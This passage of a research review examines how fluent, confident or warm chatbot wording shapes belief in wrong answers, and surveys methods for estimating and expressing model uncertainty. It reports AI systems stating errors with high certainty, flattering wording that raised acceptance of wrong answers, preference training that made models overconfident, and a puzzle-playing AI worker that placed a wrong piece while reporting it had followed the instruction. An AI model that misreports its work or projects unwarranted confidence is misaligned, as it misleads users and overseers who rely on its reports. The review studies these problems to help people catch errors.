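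Readers may also ignore how easy a statement is to process when they have better information for judging it. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants learned whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. They relied entirely on this information, and adding a picture, which gave no evidence but presumably made the statement easier to process, had no effect. A reader's opinion of ChatGPT could likewise matter more than how fluently it writes.

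### Eloquent errors and curt facts

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested chatbot wording directly in *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (November 2026). They combined high and low fluency with true and false content, and their readers had passed a quiz on the subject. The main result, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, was that users rated an eloquent system with incorrect information as highly as a curt system with correct answers.

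This comparison involves only two of the four combinations, so the equal ratings have more than one possible explanation. Suppose the eloquent system with wrong answers and the curt system with right answers both scored 5 on a seven-point scale. If a curt system with wrong answers scored 4, then errors lowered the rating by a point and eloquence raised it by a point. If that system also scored 5, then neither errors nor eloquence changed the rating. According to the university's headline, fluent language made the hallucinating chatbot credible, which fits the first possibility. In that case, eloquence would have raised these readers' ratings about as much as correct answers did.

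The quiz makes the result more worrying, because readers who know a subject are more likely to notice false claims about it. But a high rating for a chatbot doesn't prove that a reader believed a particular statement. Wänke and Hansen (2015) explain in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people both like and believe things more when they are easier to process. Even the trained evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and other qualities, so a rating for credibility may be partly a rating for style.

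### Polish, tone, length and warmth

An eloquent answer is likely to have better grammar than a curt one, but it may also sound surer, run longer and be friendlier, so it is hard to tell which of these qualities makes people believe it. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reports an early example, in which Purdue University researchers found misinformation in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, and people trusted the answers because they were polite and well-spoken. The answers were also wordier than human ones, so their length may have impressed people as much as their politeness.

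Grammatical polish is the least tested of these features in people. *Chatbots language design* (2021) comes fairly close to testing it. Its researchers wrote pairs of replies from a tourist assistant that gave the same information in different registers, meaning styles suited to different situations. Participants were told that a chatbot had produced all the replies, and they rated them for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience. The results suggested that an appropriate register matters to how people perceive a chatbot. But an appropriate register isn't necessarily polished, since a tourist may prefer a relaxed reply to a formal one.

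Steyvers and colleagues varied tone and length separately, and readers believed an answer more when its explanation sounded confident or was longer. More than a third of the answers in their study were wrong, and readers were poor at telling which, so a confident tone must have increased belief in many errors. Price and Stone's participants tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser. These results come closest to showing a preference for assertive wrong answers, but participants in neither study had to choose between a firm wrong answer and a hesitant right one, which would be a much harder test of that preference.

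In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of warm wording by giving 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Three of the answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Some participants saw a neutral reply, while others saw the same reply rewritten with emojis and emotional words, beginning "Amazing question!" and ending with a friendly offer to say more. All participants could search the web.

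People had roughly double the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when the chatbot was warm rather than neutral (log-odds coefficient 0.72, e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would accept it from the warm one about 67% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the true odds could be anywhere from about 1.08 times to nearly four times as high with the warm chatbot.

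Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect of warmth on overreliance, but their figures fit at least as well with the broader explanation that warmth made people more willing to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The coefficient for right answers was 0.66, almost the same as for wrong answers, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth had no significant effect on how often people chose the right answer, perhaps partly because those who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer still had to choose among three remaining options, two of which were also wrong.

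The result needs replication, because it was the only significant effect of warmth in five analyses of agreement and accuracy. The warm replies also contained extra words and a compliment, so even this experiment didn't completely isolate warmth. Participants rated the neutral chatbot fairly warm too, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Comparison with a colder chatbot might have shown a larger difference.

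Other research on a chatbot's manner has produced differing findings. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the chatbots gave misinformation, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had people take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and concluded that politeness made users less susceptible to AI hallucinations (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*). Politeness and friendliness may affect readers differently, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

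### AI reviewers and hedged papers

Some researchers and conferences now use language models to help with peer review. Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested whether style affects the reviews these models give. They used 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged one, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones had 0.8. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

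The table shows how often each version scored higher; the rest were ties. Vasu and colleagues counted a score above 4.5 as acceptance, and the table also shows how often only one version was accepted.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only hedged version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
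| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models favored the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average scores differed by only 0.1 to 0.8 points, but this was enough to change the outcome for papers near the threshold. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL scored nearly every paper well above the threshold, so confident wording almost never changed their decisions.

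Vasu and colleagues tested polish separately by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in two grammatical versions, one with the richer vocabulary typical of native English writers and one with the plainer vocabulary typical of non-native writers. The difference in vocabulary had almost no effect on the scores. To check that the experiment could detect a preference, the researchers told three of the models to give weight to style, and these then favored the native-like versions by ratios of 2.2 to 6.8. In a smaller test on 126 papers, all six models more often gave the higher score to a confident paper in non-native style than to a hedged one in native style, and the difference was significant for four of them. Tone affected these models' scores much more than polish did, although the experiment didn't test bad grammar.

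Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words. The hedged versions had about nine times as many, while the confident versions were closer to the originals. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above them. Vasu and colleagues also tested three models by adding hedges to the confident papers, which lowered scores in all three. Removing "boosters", words that stress certainty, clearly affected scores in only one of the three. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested similarly scored plain statements above both hedges and expressions of certainty.

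Vasu and colleagues regard the preference for confident wording as a bias because the research behind each pair of papers is identical. That is mostly fair, but hedging can change what a sentence claims. In an example from their introduction, a method that works "while preserving" a paper's content becomes one that works "while seeking to preserve" it, which leaves open whether the method succeeds. The hedged versions also scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals (0.895 compared with 0.965). Part of the preference may therefore reflect the hedged versions' weaker claims.

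No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so the experiment doesn't show that human referees would do the same. It also doesn't involve wrong answers. The result still matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. If the checking model marks answers down for hedging, training on its scores will produce a model that hedges less, whether or not the hedges were accurate.

### When good prose was a fair sign

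Readers may have had good reason to trust good writing. If competent people generally write better about their subject than incompetent people do, prose quality is a useful clue to an author's competence. Magnus and Tao both argue that this used to be true and that, because of AI, it no longer is.

Laboratory experiments support part of this defense by showing that experience can change people's habit of treating easily processed statements as true. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people form this habit because they have learned that ease and truth tend to go together. In one experiment, participants learned that easy statements tended to be false, and afterwards they judged easy statements true less often than hard ones. In another, participants learned this from statements that color contrast made easy to read, then applied it to statements that were easy because they had seen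 them before.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that people had more trouble learning to associate ease of processing with falsehood when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color. In both studies, participants needed training to change their judgments. Chatbot users get comparable training only if they find out which answers were wrong.

It is less certain that good prose went with competence. The best evidence here is from Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that among preprints without traces of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. This supports the idea that style was once a sign of merit. But complex writing is often harder to read, so the result doesn't show that readability was a sign of merit.

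Judging a report's accuracy by its polish can be reasonable when people write the reports but misleading when a model does. Suppose polished reports by human authors are wrong 5% of the time and clumsy ones 25% of the time. If a model writes every report well but gets 10% wrong, a reader who expects 5% will trust it too much. If the model gets only 3% wrong, the same reader will trust it slightly too little. The habit leads to too much trust only when the model is less accurate than human authors who write equally well.

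Researchers could test the defense with answers that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as exam scripts or posts on programming forums. Editors who don't know the subject would score the writing, and specialists would mark the content. If the writing scores predicted correctness with an AUROC clearly above 0.5, that would mean readers had good reason to use prose as a guide. Researchers could also compare several answers by the same author, because good prose might reveal which authors are competent without revealing which of a competent author's answers are wrong.

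### How much wording adds to the problem

Wording affects belief, but the measured effects range from very small for colored text to possibly large, though uncertain, for warmth. Most of the evidence suggests that people believe answers more in general, whether right or wrong. This gives modest support to the view that fluent wording removes a cue to error, since a confident tone can remove that warning and also make the error more persuasive. The evidence doesn't show that polished wording itself makes people worse at finding errors.

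Readers responded to ease and confidence long before chatbots existed, which supports the shared-failing view. The results are mixed for the recoverable-doubt view. Readers adjust their belief to an answer's tone, so wording that matched a model's internal confidence could help them. But if a company makes its model hedge more, users and the AI systems that grade it may rate its answers lower. Supporters of the checking view can point to the learning experiments, in which people stopped treating ease as a sign of truth after they had evidence that it wasn't one.

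A decisive experiment would use one set of right and wrong answers, vary their polish, tone, length and warmth independently, and measure how each feature changed readers' acceptance of right and wrong answers. Style would be raising belief in general if readers accepted more of both and could still tell them apart as well as before, as measured by AUROC, but it would be hiding errors if acceptance rose mainly for wrong answers. If each reader rated one answer, the experiment would need about 930 readers for each of the two versions compared to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of Reber and Schwarz's colors.

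## Estimating doubt from token probabilities and repeated answers

Readers believe a firm answer more than a doubtful one, so a model would help them by sounding less sure when its answer is more likely to be wrong. To do this, it needs an estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers have tried to get this estimate from token probabilities, the variation among repeated answers, the model's reply when asked how sure it is, and the numbers it computes internally as it writes.

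### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.59 and one of 50 tokens scores about 0.005. Researchers usually correct for length by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this correction has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

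The correction can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence giving the year a museum opened. Nine of the tokens each have a probability of 0.99, but the year has a probability of only 0.4. The product is 0.37, while the geometric mean is 0.90. Someone who saw only the score of 0.90 couldn't tell that the model had given the year a probability of 0.4.

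A true answer can also score low because there are many ways to say it. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to Paris as the capital of France, split equally among six wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so that each gets 15%. On a harder question, the same model might give 30% to a wrong year that it would write in only one way, which is twice the score of each correct wording for Paris.

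In *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024), five people checked facts in text from a model, using an interface that could display token probabilities. Four of them looked at the probabilities, and all four concluded that the probabilities weren't enough to judge how sure the model was of its meaning. One explained that a low probability might only reflect a choice between "footballer" and "football player".

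Token probabilities work best when a single token contains the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice and short trivia questions, and found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did.

### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues get around the wording problem by comparing meanings. Their method has three steps. The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups. This number is the semantic entropy:

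H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about an opening date ten times, giving 1986 six times, 1987 three times and 1985 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different answers give the highest possible value, ln 10, or about 2.30.

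This version only counts answers, while the main version weights each answer by its token probabilities. The two perform about equally well, so the method also works when only the text is available.

The score depends only on how the answers are divided, so it would still be 0.90 if the model had given the wrong year six times and the right one three times. More seriously, a model that gives the same false answer all ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as a model that is right every time.

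The method worked well in one example from the study. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 answered at various times that it regulates a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, a step in cell division, and the metabolism of fats. STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, so only the last answer was close. Each answer could have come from a textbook, but the disagreement among them showed that the model was guessing.

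Grouping can also go wrong. When the model dated the launch of a British satellite service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the software put the two answers in different groups and reported uncertainty where there was none.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the exact wordings scored 0.691. A third method, which shows the model its own answers and takes the probability it gives to "True", scored 0.698. These scores count every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, so its score on the arbitrary errors it was designed for must be higher.

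A long text is harder to check this way because two versions of a biography may differ only in which facts they include. Farquhar and colleagues used software to split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. On 150 claims about 21 people, disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

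Semantic entropy is one of several ways to measure disagreement. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, found that the best measure depended on the model and the questions, so they combine several. For each measure, they calculate how unusual the new value would be among questions the model answers correctly, and they flag the answer if the values together are unusual enough. This lets a user set the rate of false alarms in advance, provided that new questions resemble the ones used to set it.

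### Asking the model how sure it is

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. How well this works depends on the model. Of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with a Brier score of 0.367. Stating 50% every time would have given it a better score of 0.25. Nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25%, the level of a blind guess among four options, or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and the answers it gave higher probabilities were more often right. In every family, the larger model of a generation scored better than the smaller one.

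Stated confidence is much more useful when combined with repeated answers. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 subjects. They measured the models' stated confidence, the share of answers that agreed with the most common one, and the average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each.

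| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science, health and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Law alone | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

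In all three broad groups, scoring two answers on both agreement and stated confidence worked better than scoring eight answers on either signal alone. An example suggests why. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on two questions. On the first, it gives the same answer twice, so the combined score is (1 + 0.95) / 2, or about 0.98. On the second, its two answers differ, so agreement is 0.5 and the combined score is about 0.73. Stated confidence alone couldn't have separated the two questions. With two answers, agreement has only two possible values, so many questions tie, and stated confidence can break those ties.

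Law is the exception. A model's stated confidence in a single legal answer was barely informative, and even using both signals across eight answers gave only 0.681. A law firm that used these scores to decide which answers to check would benefit much less than an engineering firm.

### Reading doubt from internal activity

Before a model produces token probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small program that estimates from these numbers whether the text is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

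Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that mark false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. To train the probes, the researchers had models write long answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labeled it as supported or not. The probes learned to predict these labels from the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

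The table shows the AUROC of several methods on answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The stronger probe also makes small adjustments to the model.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics | Extra computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen tokens | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 | Almost none |
| Spread of the token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 | Almost none |
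| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Several more answers, plus grouping |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 | Almost none |
| Stronger probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Almost none |

The probes did best on every type of question, including medical and mathematical questions from test sets outside their training data. On long answers, semantic entropy was no better than token probabilities, although it required several times as much computation. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even wider gap for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, where a simple probe scored 0.90 and the spread of token probabilities scored 0.51.

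The stronger probe would be useful to the reviewer in the earlier example. On long factual answers, it caught 72% of the false items at a setting that also flagged 10% of the true ones. In a text with 100 names and dates, 10 of them false, it would flag about 7 false items and 9 true ones. Checking those 16 items would catch one more error than checking the imaginary author's 20 hesitant answers.

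Three of the ten errors would still get through. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for real use, partly because a model that used them to decline doubtful questions lost about half of its correct answers in achieving a meaningful reduction in errors. That is a large loss if the model refuses to answer. The loss is smaller if a person checks the flagged answers, because the correct ones can be kept.

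Other probes have done much worse. One that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024 had an average AUROC of 0.687, below that of semantic entropy, and it performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Training data may explain much of the difference. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. Their labeling system is also imperfect. When they planted errors in Wikipedia passages, it found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

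A probe built on one model could detect false items in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's text, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Because the probe has no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the other text, it must be detecting something about the claims themselves, such as whether they are familiar to the model processing them. This complicates the idea that a probe measures a model's hidden doubt. Moran's finding that models' confidence mostly follows the general difficulty of a question supports this interpretation. The signal is equally useful to a reviewer whether it reflects the model's doubt or a property of the claims.

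### What each method costs

Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and semantic entropy also requires a model to compare them. Reasoning models use the most computation because they generate a long chain of reasoning for each answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating semantic entropy with less computation.

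Another approach trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. With Llama-2-7B, the probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) did worse than methods that use ten times as much computation, but better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. Like semantic entropy, they probably miss errors that the model always repeats, because they are trained to predict disagreement between answers and such errors produce none.

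Obeso and colleagues' probes take almost no compute to run, but training them requires thousands of web-checked examples. A company that serves millions of users could easily justify that work, but a hospital with a few hundred questions a week would do better to ask the model each question twice and combine the agreement between its answers with its stated confidence.

### Errors made with high certainty

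All these methods depend on wrong answers looking different from right ones, and some wrong answers don't. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can give the right answer. They selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different setting, such as a request from a child who wants help with a school project. This change sometimes made the model answer wrongly.

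Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty about each answer using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the cutoff, so a reviewer who checked only the uncertain answers would have missed them.

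These errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the high-certainty errors that a model made in the child's setting with those it made in a second setting, a story about two students taking a test. For Llama on trivia questions, 27% of the errors made in either setting were made in both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

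The range of 10% to 40% applies only to errors on questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly. Simhi and colleagues excluded false answers that a model gives consistently, such as common misconceptions from its training text. Those would also look certain, so the share of all errors that these measures miss could be higher or lower. The models tested were also small and dated from 2024.

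Hidden states may reveal some errors that repeated answers don't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places to look for doubt: the updates that parts of the model make to its hidden states, the hidden states themselves, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each can be calculated from the one before, so information can be lost at each step but not added. In the paper's example, a small model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, so its semantic entropy was low, but its hidden state resembled those that go with uncertainty.

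The extra information in token probabilities isn't always easier to use. When Liang and colleagues asked the same model for an opinion, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although all its answers took the same position. Comparing the meanings of the answers worked better in that case. Both examples are illustrations from a model with half a billion parameters, so they show that a hidden state can contain a warning missing from the answer, but not how often it does.

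### How training and reasoning distort the signals

The usual later stages of training can make a model's probabilities less trustworthy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers agree, the confidence is 70%. In more than 650 tests, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but models with later training were often overconfident.

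Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each stage of training rewards. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its favorite answers but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would help it predict its training text, and pretraining is good at finding such easy improvements. Preference training rewards answers that people like, so it doesn't correct the mismatch. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, the base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version with added preference training was not.

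This damage matters less if the ranking of answers survives, as it did in the models Terranova and colleagues tested. A developer can repair calibration by comparing past scores with how often those answers were right. If answers scored at 90% have been right 65% of the time, the system can display 65%.

A reasoning model often reaches its answer partway through its reasoning, so the tokens are almost certain by the time it writes the answer out. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of such final answers on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They found a calibration error of 0.36, but also an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the seven methods they compared. They describe this method as performing poorly, which is true of its calibration, but it would have worked well for a reviewer who only wanted to know which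 answers to check first.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because most of the tokens are easy to predict. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, found that mean token probability had an average calibration error of 42 percentage points on competition mathematics. They reduced this to 13 points by instead having a second model read the same reasoning and counting the places where the two models made very different predictions about the next token. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by 9 points for each such place, to a minimum of 5%.

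These errors probably come from sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One model answered 76% of the easiest set correctly, so its confidence scores could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 24 points on average, yet the reported error was 45 points. The improvement could be smaller in ordinary use, where most answers are right.

Reasoning can also make a model seem underconfident. When base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. This underconfidence wastes a reviewer's time on correct answers but doesn't hide errors.

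### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that commercial providers often withhold token probabilities, and outsiders can't see the hidden states of closed models at all. Customers can still ask for a probability or compare repeated answers. They can also have an open model process the text and use its token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge or style.

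The probes that worked on other models' text show that a second model's uncertainty can still be informative. Li and colleagues also tested their counting method on reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2, treating it as a closed model. Two smaller models read the reasoning, and the software used their disagreements to correct DeepSeek's stated confidence. The calibration error fell from 32–40 points to 14–16. The method requires the text of the reasoning, so it won't work with a provider that shows only the answer.

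The larger problem is that only the companies that make closed models can use the best-performing methods on them. Outsiders can't test whether a probe would work as well on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra as it does on Llama.

### Turning a number into words

Once a system has a good estimate, it can display the number or express it in words. Leaving the choice of words to the model is risky, because Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedges changes from one kind of question to another. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) choose the hedge outside the model that wrote the answer. Their method retrieves suitable phrases, not documents about the question.

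The method starts with a dictionary of hedges. A model inserts each phrase into a set of sentences, and several other models rate how confident the results sound. This gives every phrase an average rating and a measure of how much the ratings vary. The system then estimates its confidence in an answer and corrects the estimate using a record of right and wrong answers. It finds the phrases whose ratings are closest to the corrected estimate, and a model rewrites the answer with them.

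The correction is a simple formula:

corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(original confidence) + b)

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), σ is its inverse, and w and b are two numbers fitted to the record. If, for example, w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, an original confidence of 90% becomes about 65%, and 60% becomes about 43%. As long as w is positive, the formula never changes the order of the answers, so it can improve calibration but not AUROC. If a system's confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, they still won't after the correction, though the correction may lower its confidence in all of them.

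Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three sets of questions, and calibration improved by up to 58%. They also measured how much a reader who took the wording at face value would have to revise their opinion on learning the truth, and this measure improved by up to 66%. They used models to judge how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Terranova and colleagues found a range of interpretations among human readers, which suggests that people would get a less precise message.

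### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately in the first place. Damani and colleagues do this by changing the reward. In ordinary training for reasoning, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Their method subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

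p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best to state the true probability. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages a reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The average reward for stating the true probability is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

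The logarithmic score, a common alternative penalty for bad calibration, can make a deliberately wrong answer the best choice. A model with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even if it honestly stated 50% confidence. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty avoids this problem.

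The Brier reward differs from the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, which rewards a model for saying "I don't know" when its confidence falls below a threshold. With the Brier reward, an honest model never does worse than zero by answering, so it can always give its best guess and let the reader decide how much confidence is enough.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The table compares their method with ordinary training, first on similar questions and then on six other question sets.

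| Training | Questions | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Similar to training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | Similar to training | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary | Other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | Other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors. The new reward made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy, and most of the improvement in AUROC carried over to unfamiliar questions. Calibration carried over less well, with an error of 21 points on those questions. Readers could still use the confidence to compare answers, but they shouldn't take a stated 80% to mean an 80% chance of being correct.

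The method has a weakness in mathematics. A version first trained on examples of good uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped sharply. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence stated during a model's reasoning.

### How much doubt is recoverable

These results are the strongest support so far for the recoverable-doubt view. Several methods find information about errors that readers can't see in the text, and training can put some of it into the answer. The best probes scored far higher than readers who relied on models' explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The missing-cue view was right about the finished prose, but it was wrong if it means that nothing in the system distinguishes an error from a correct answer.

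It may still be right about the errors a model makes with high certainty. If developers remove or flag the doubtful answers, these errors will make up a growing share of those that remain, and readers who have learned to trust unflagged answers will struggle to catch them. People make such errors too, as the internists did on the harder cases, which gives the shared-failing view some support. The checking view also gets some support, because the best probes were trained on labels that a model produced by searching the web.

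Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could measure how much doubt is recoverable in the models people use by applying probes and repeated sampling to a set of ordinary questions and having experts mark the answers. They would then divide the wrong answers into those that changed when the model answered again and those that stayed the same, and publish an AUROC for each group. The AUROC would probably be high for the first group. If it was close to 0.5 for the second, no display of confidence could warn readers about those errors, and they could be found only by an outside check.

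## Whether showing doubt helps people catch errors

Showing people a good estimate of doubt helps only if they then accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. To test this, researchers have to count both the right and the wrong answers that people accept.

### A puzzle with well-placed and badly placed hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a two-player puzzle in which a human helper sees a pattern of four blocks and an AI worker has to build it from 24 similar-looking pieces. The helper can't see the pieces or the board. If the helper asks for the pink spiral piece and two pieces fit that description, the worker may place the wrong one and report that it has followed the instruction.

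The researchers used recordings of games in which the worker was GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. They asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to take the helper's place and judge the worker's moves. For each move, participants estimated how likely it was to be right and rated how confident the worker sounded. They also chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

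Each participant saw one of five versions of the moves. One had only the worker's original messages, and another added a view of the board. A third added a precise description of the piece the worker had placed to the original messages. The last two combined these descriptions with hedges. In one, the researchers put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they put hedges wherever the model's uncertainty was high.

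The last column of the table gives an AUROC for acceptance, treated as a yes-or-no sign that a move is right. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for Shaw and Nave's chatbot users.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Message with description | 79% | 57% | 0.61 |
| Description, with hedges on actual errors | 74% | 36% | 0.69 |
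| Description, with hedges from the model's own doubt | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 0.67 |

People who read only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Just 36% of the moves were right, so nearly two thirds of those they accepted were wrong.

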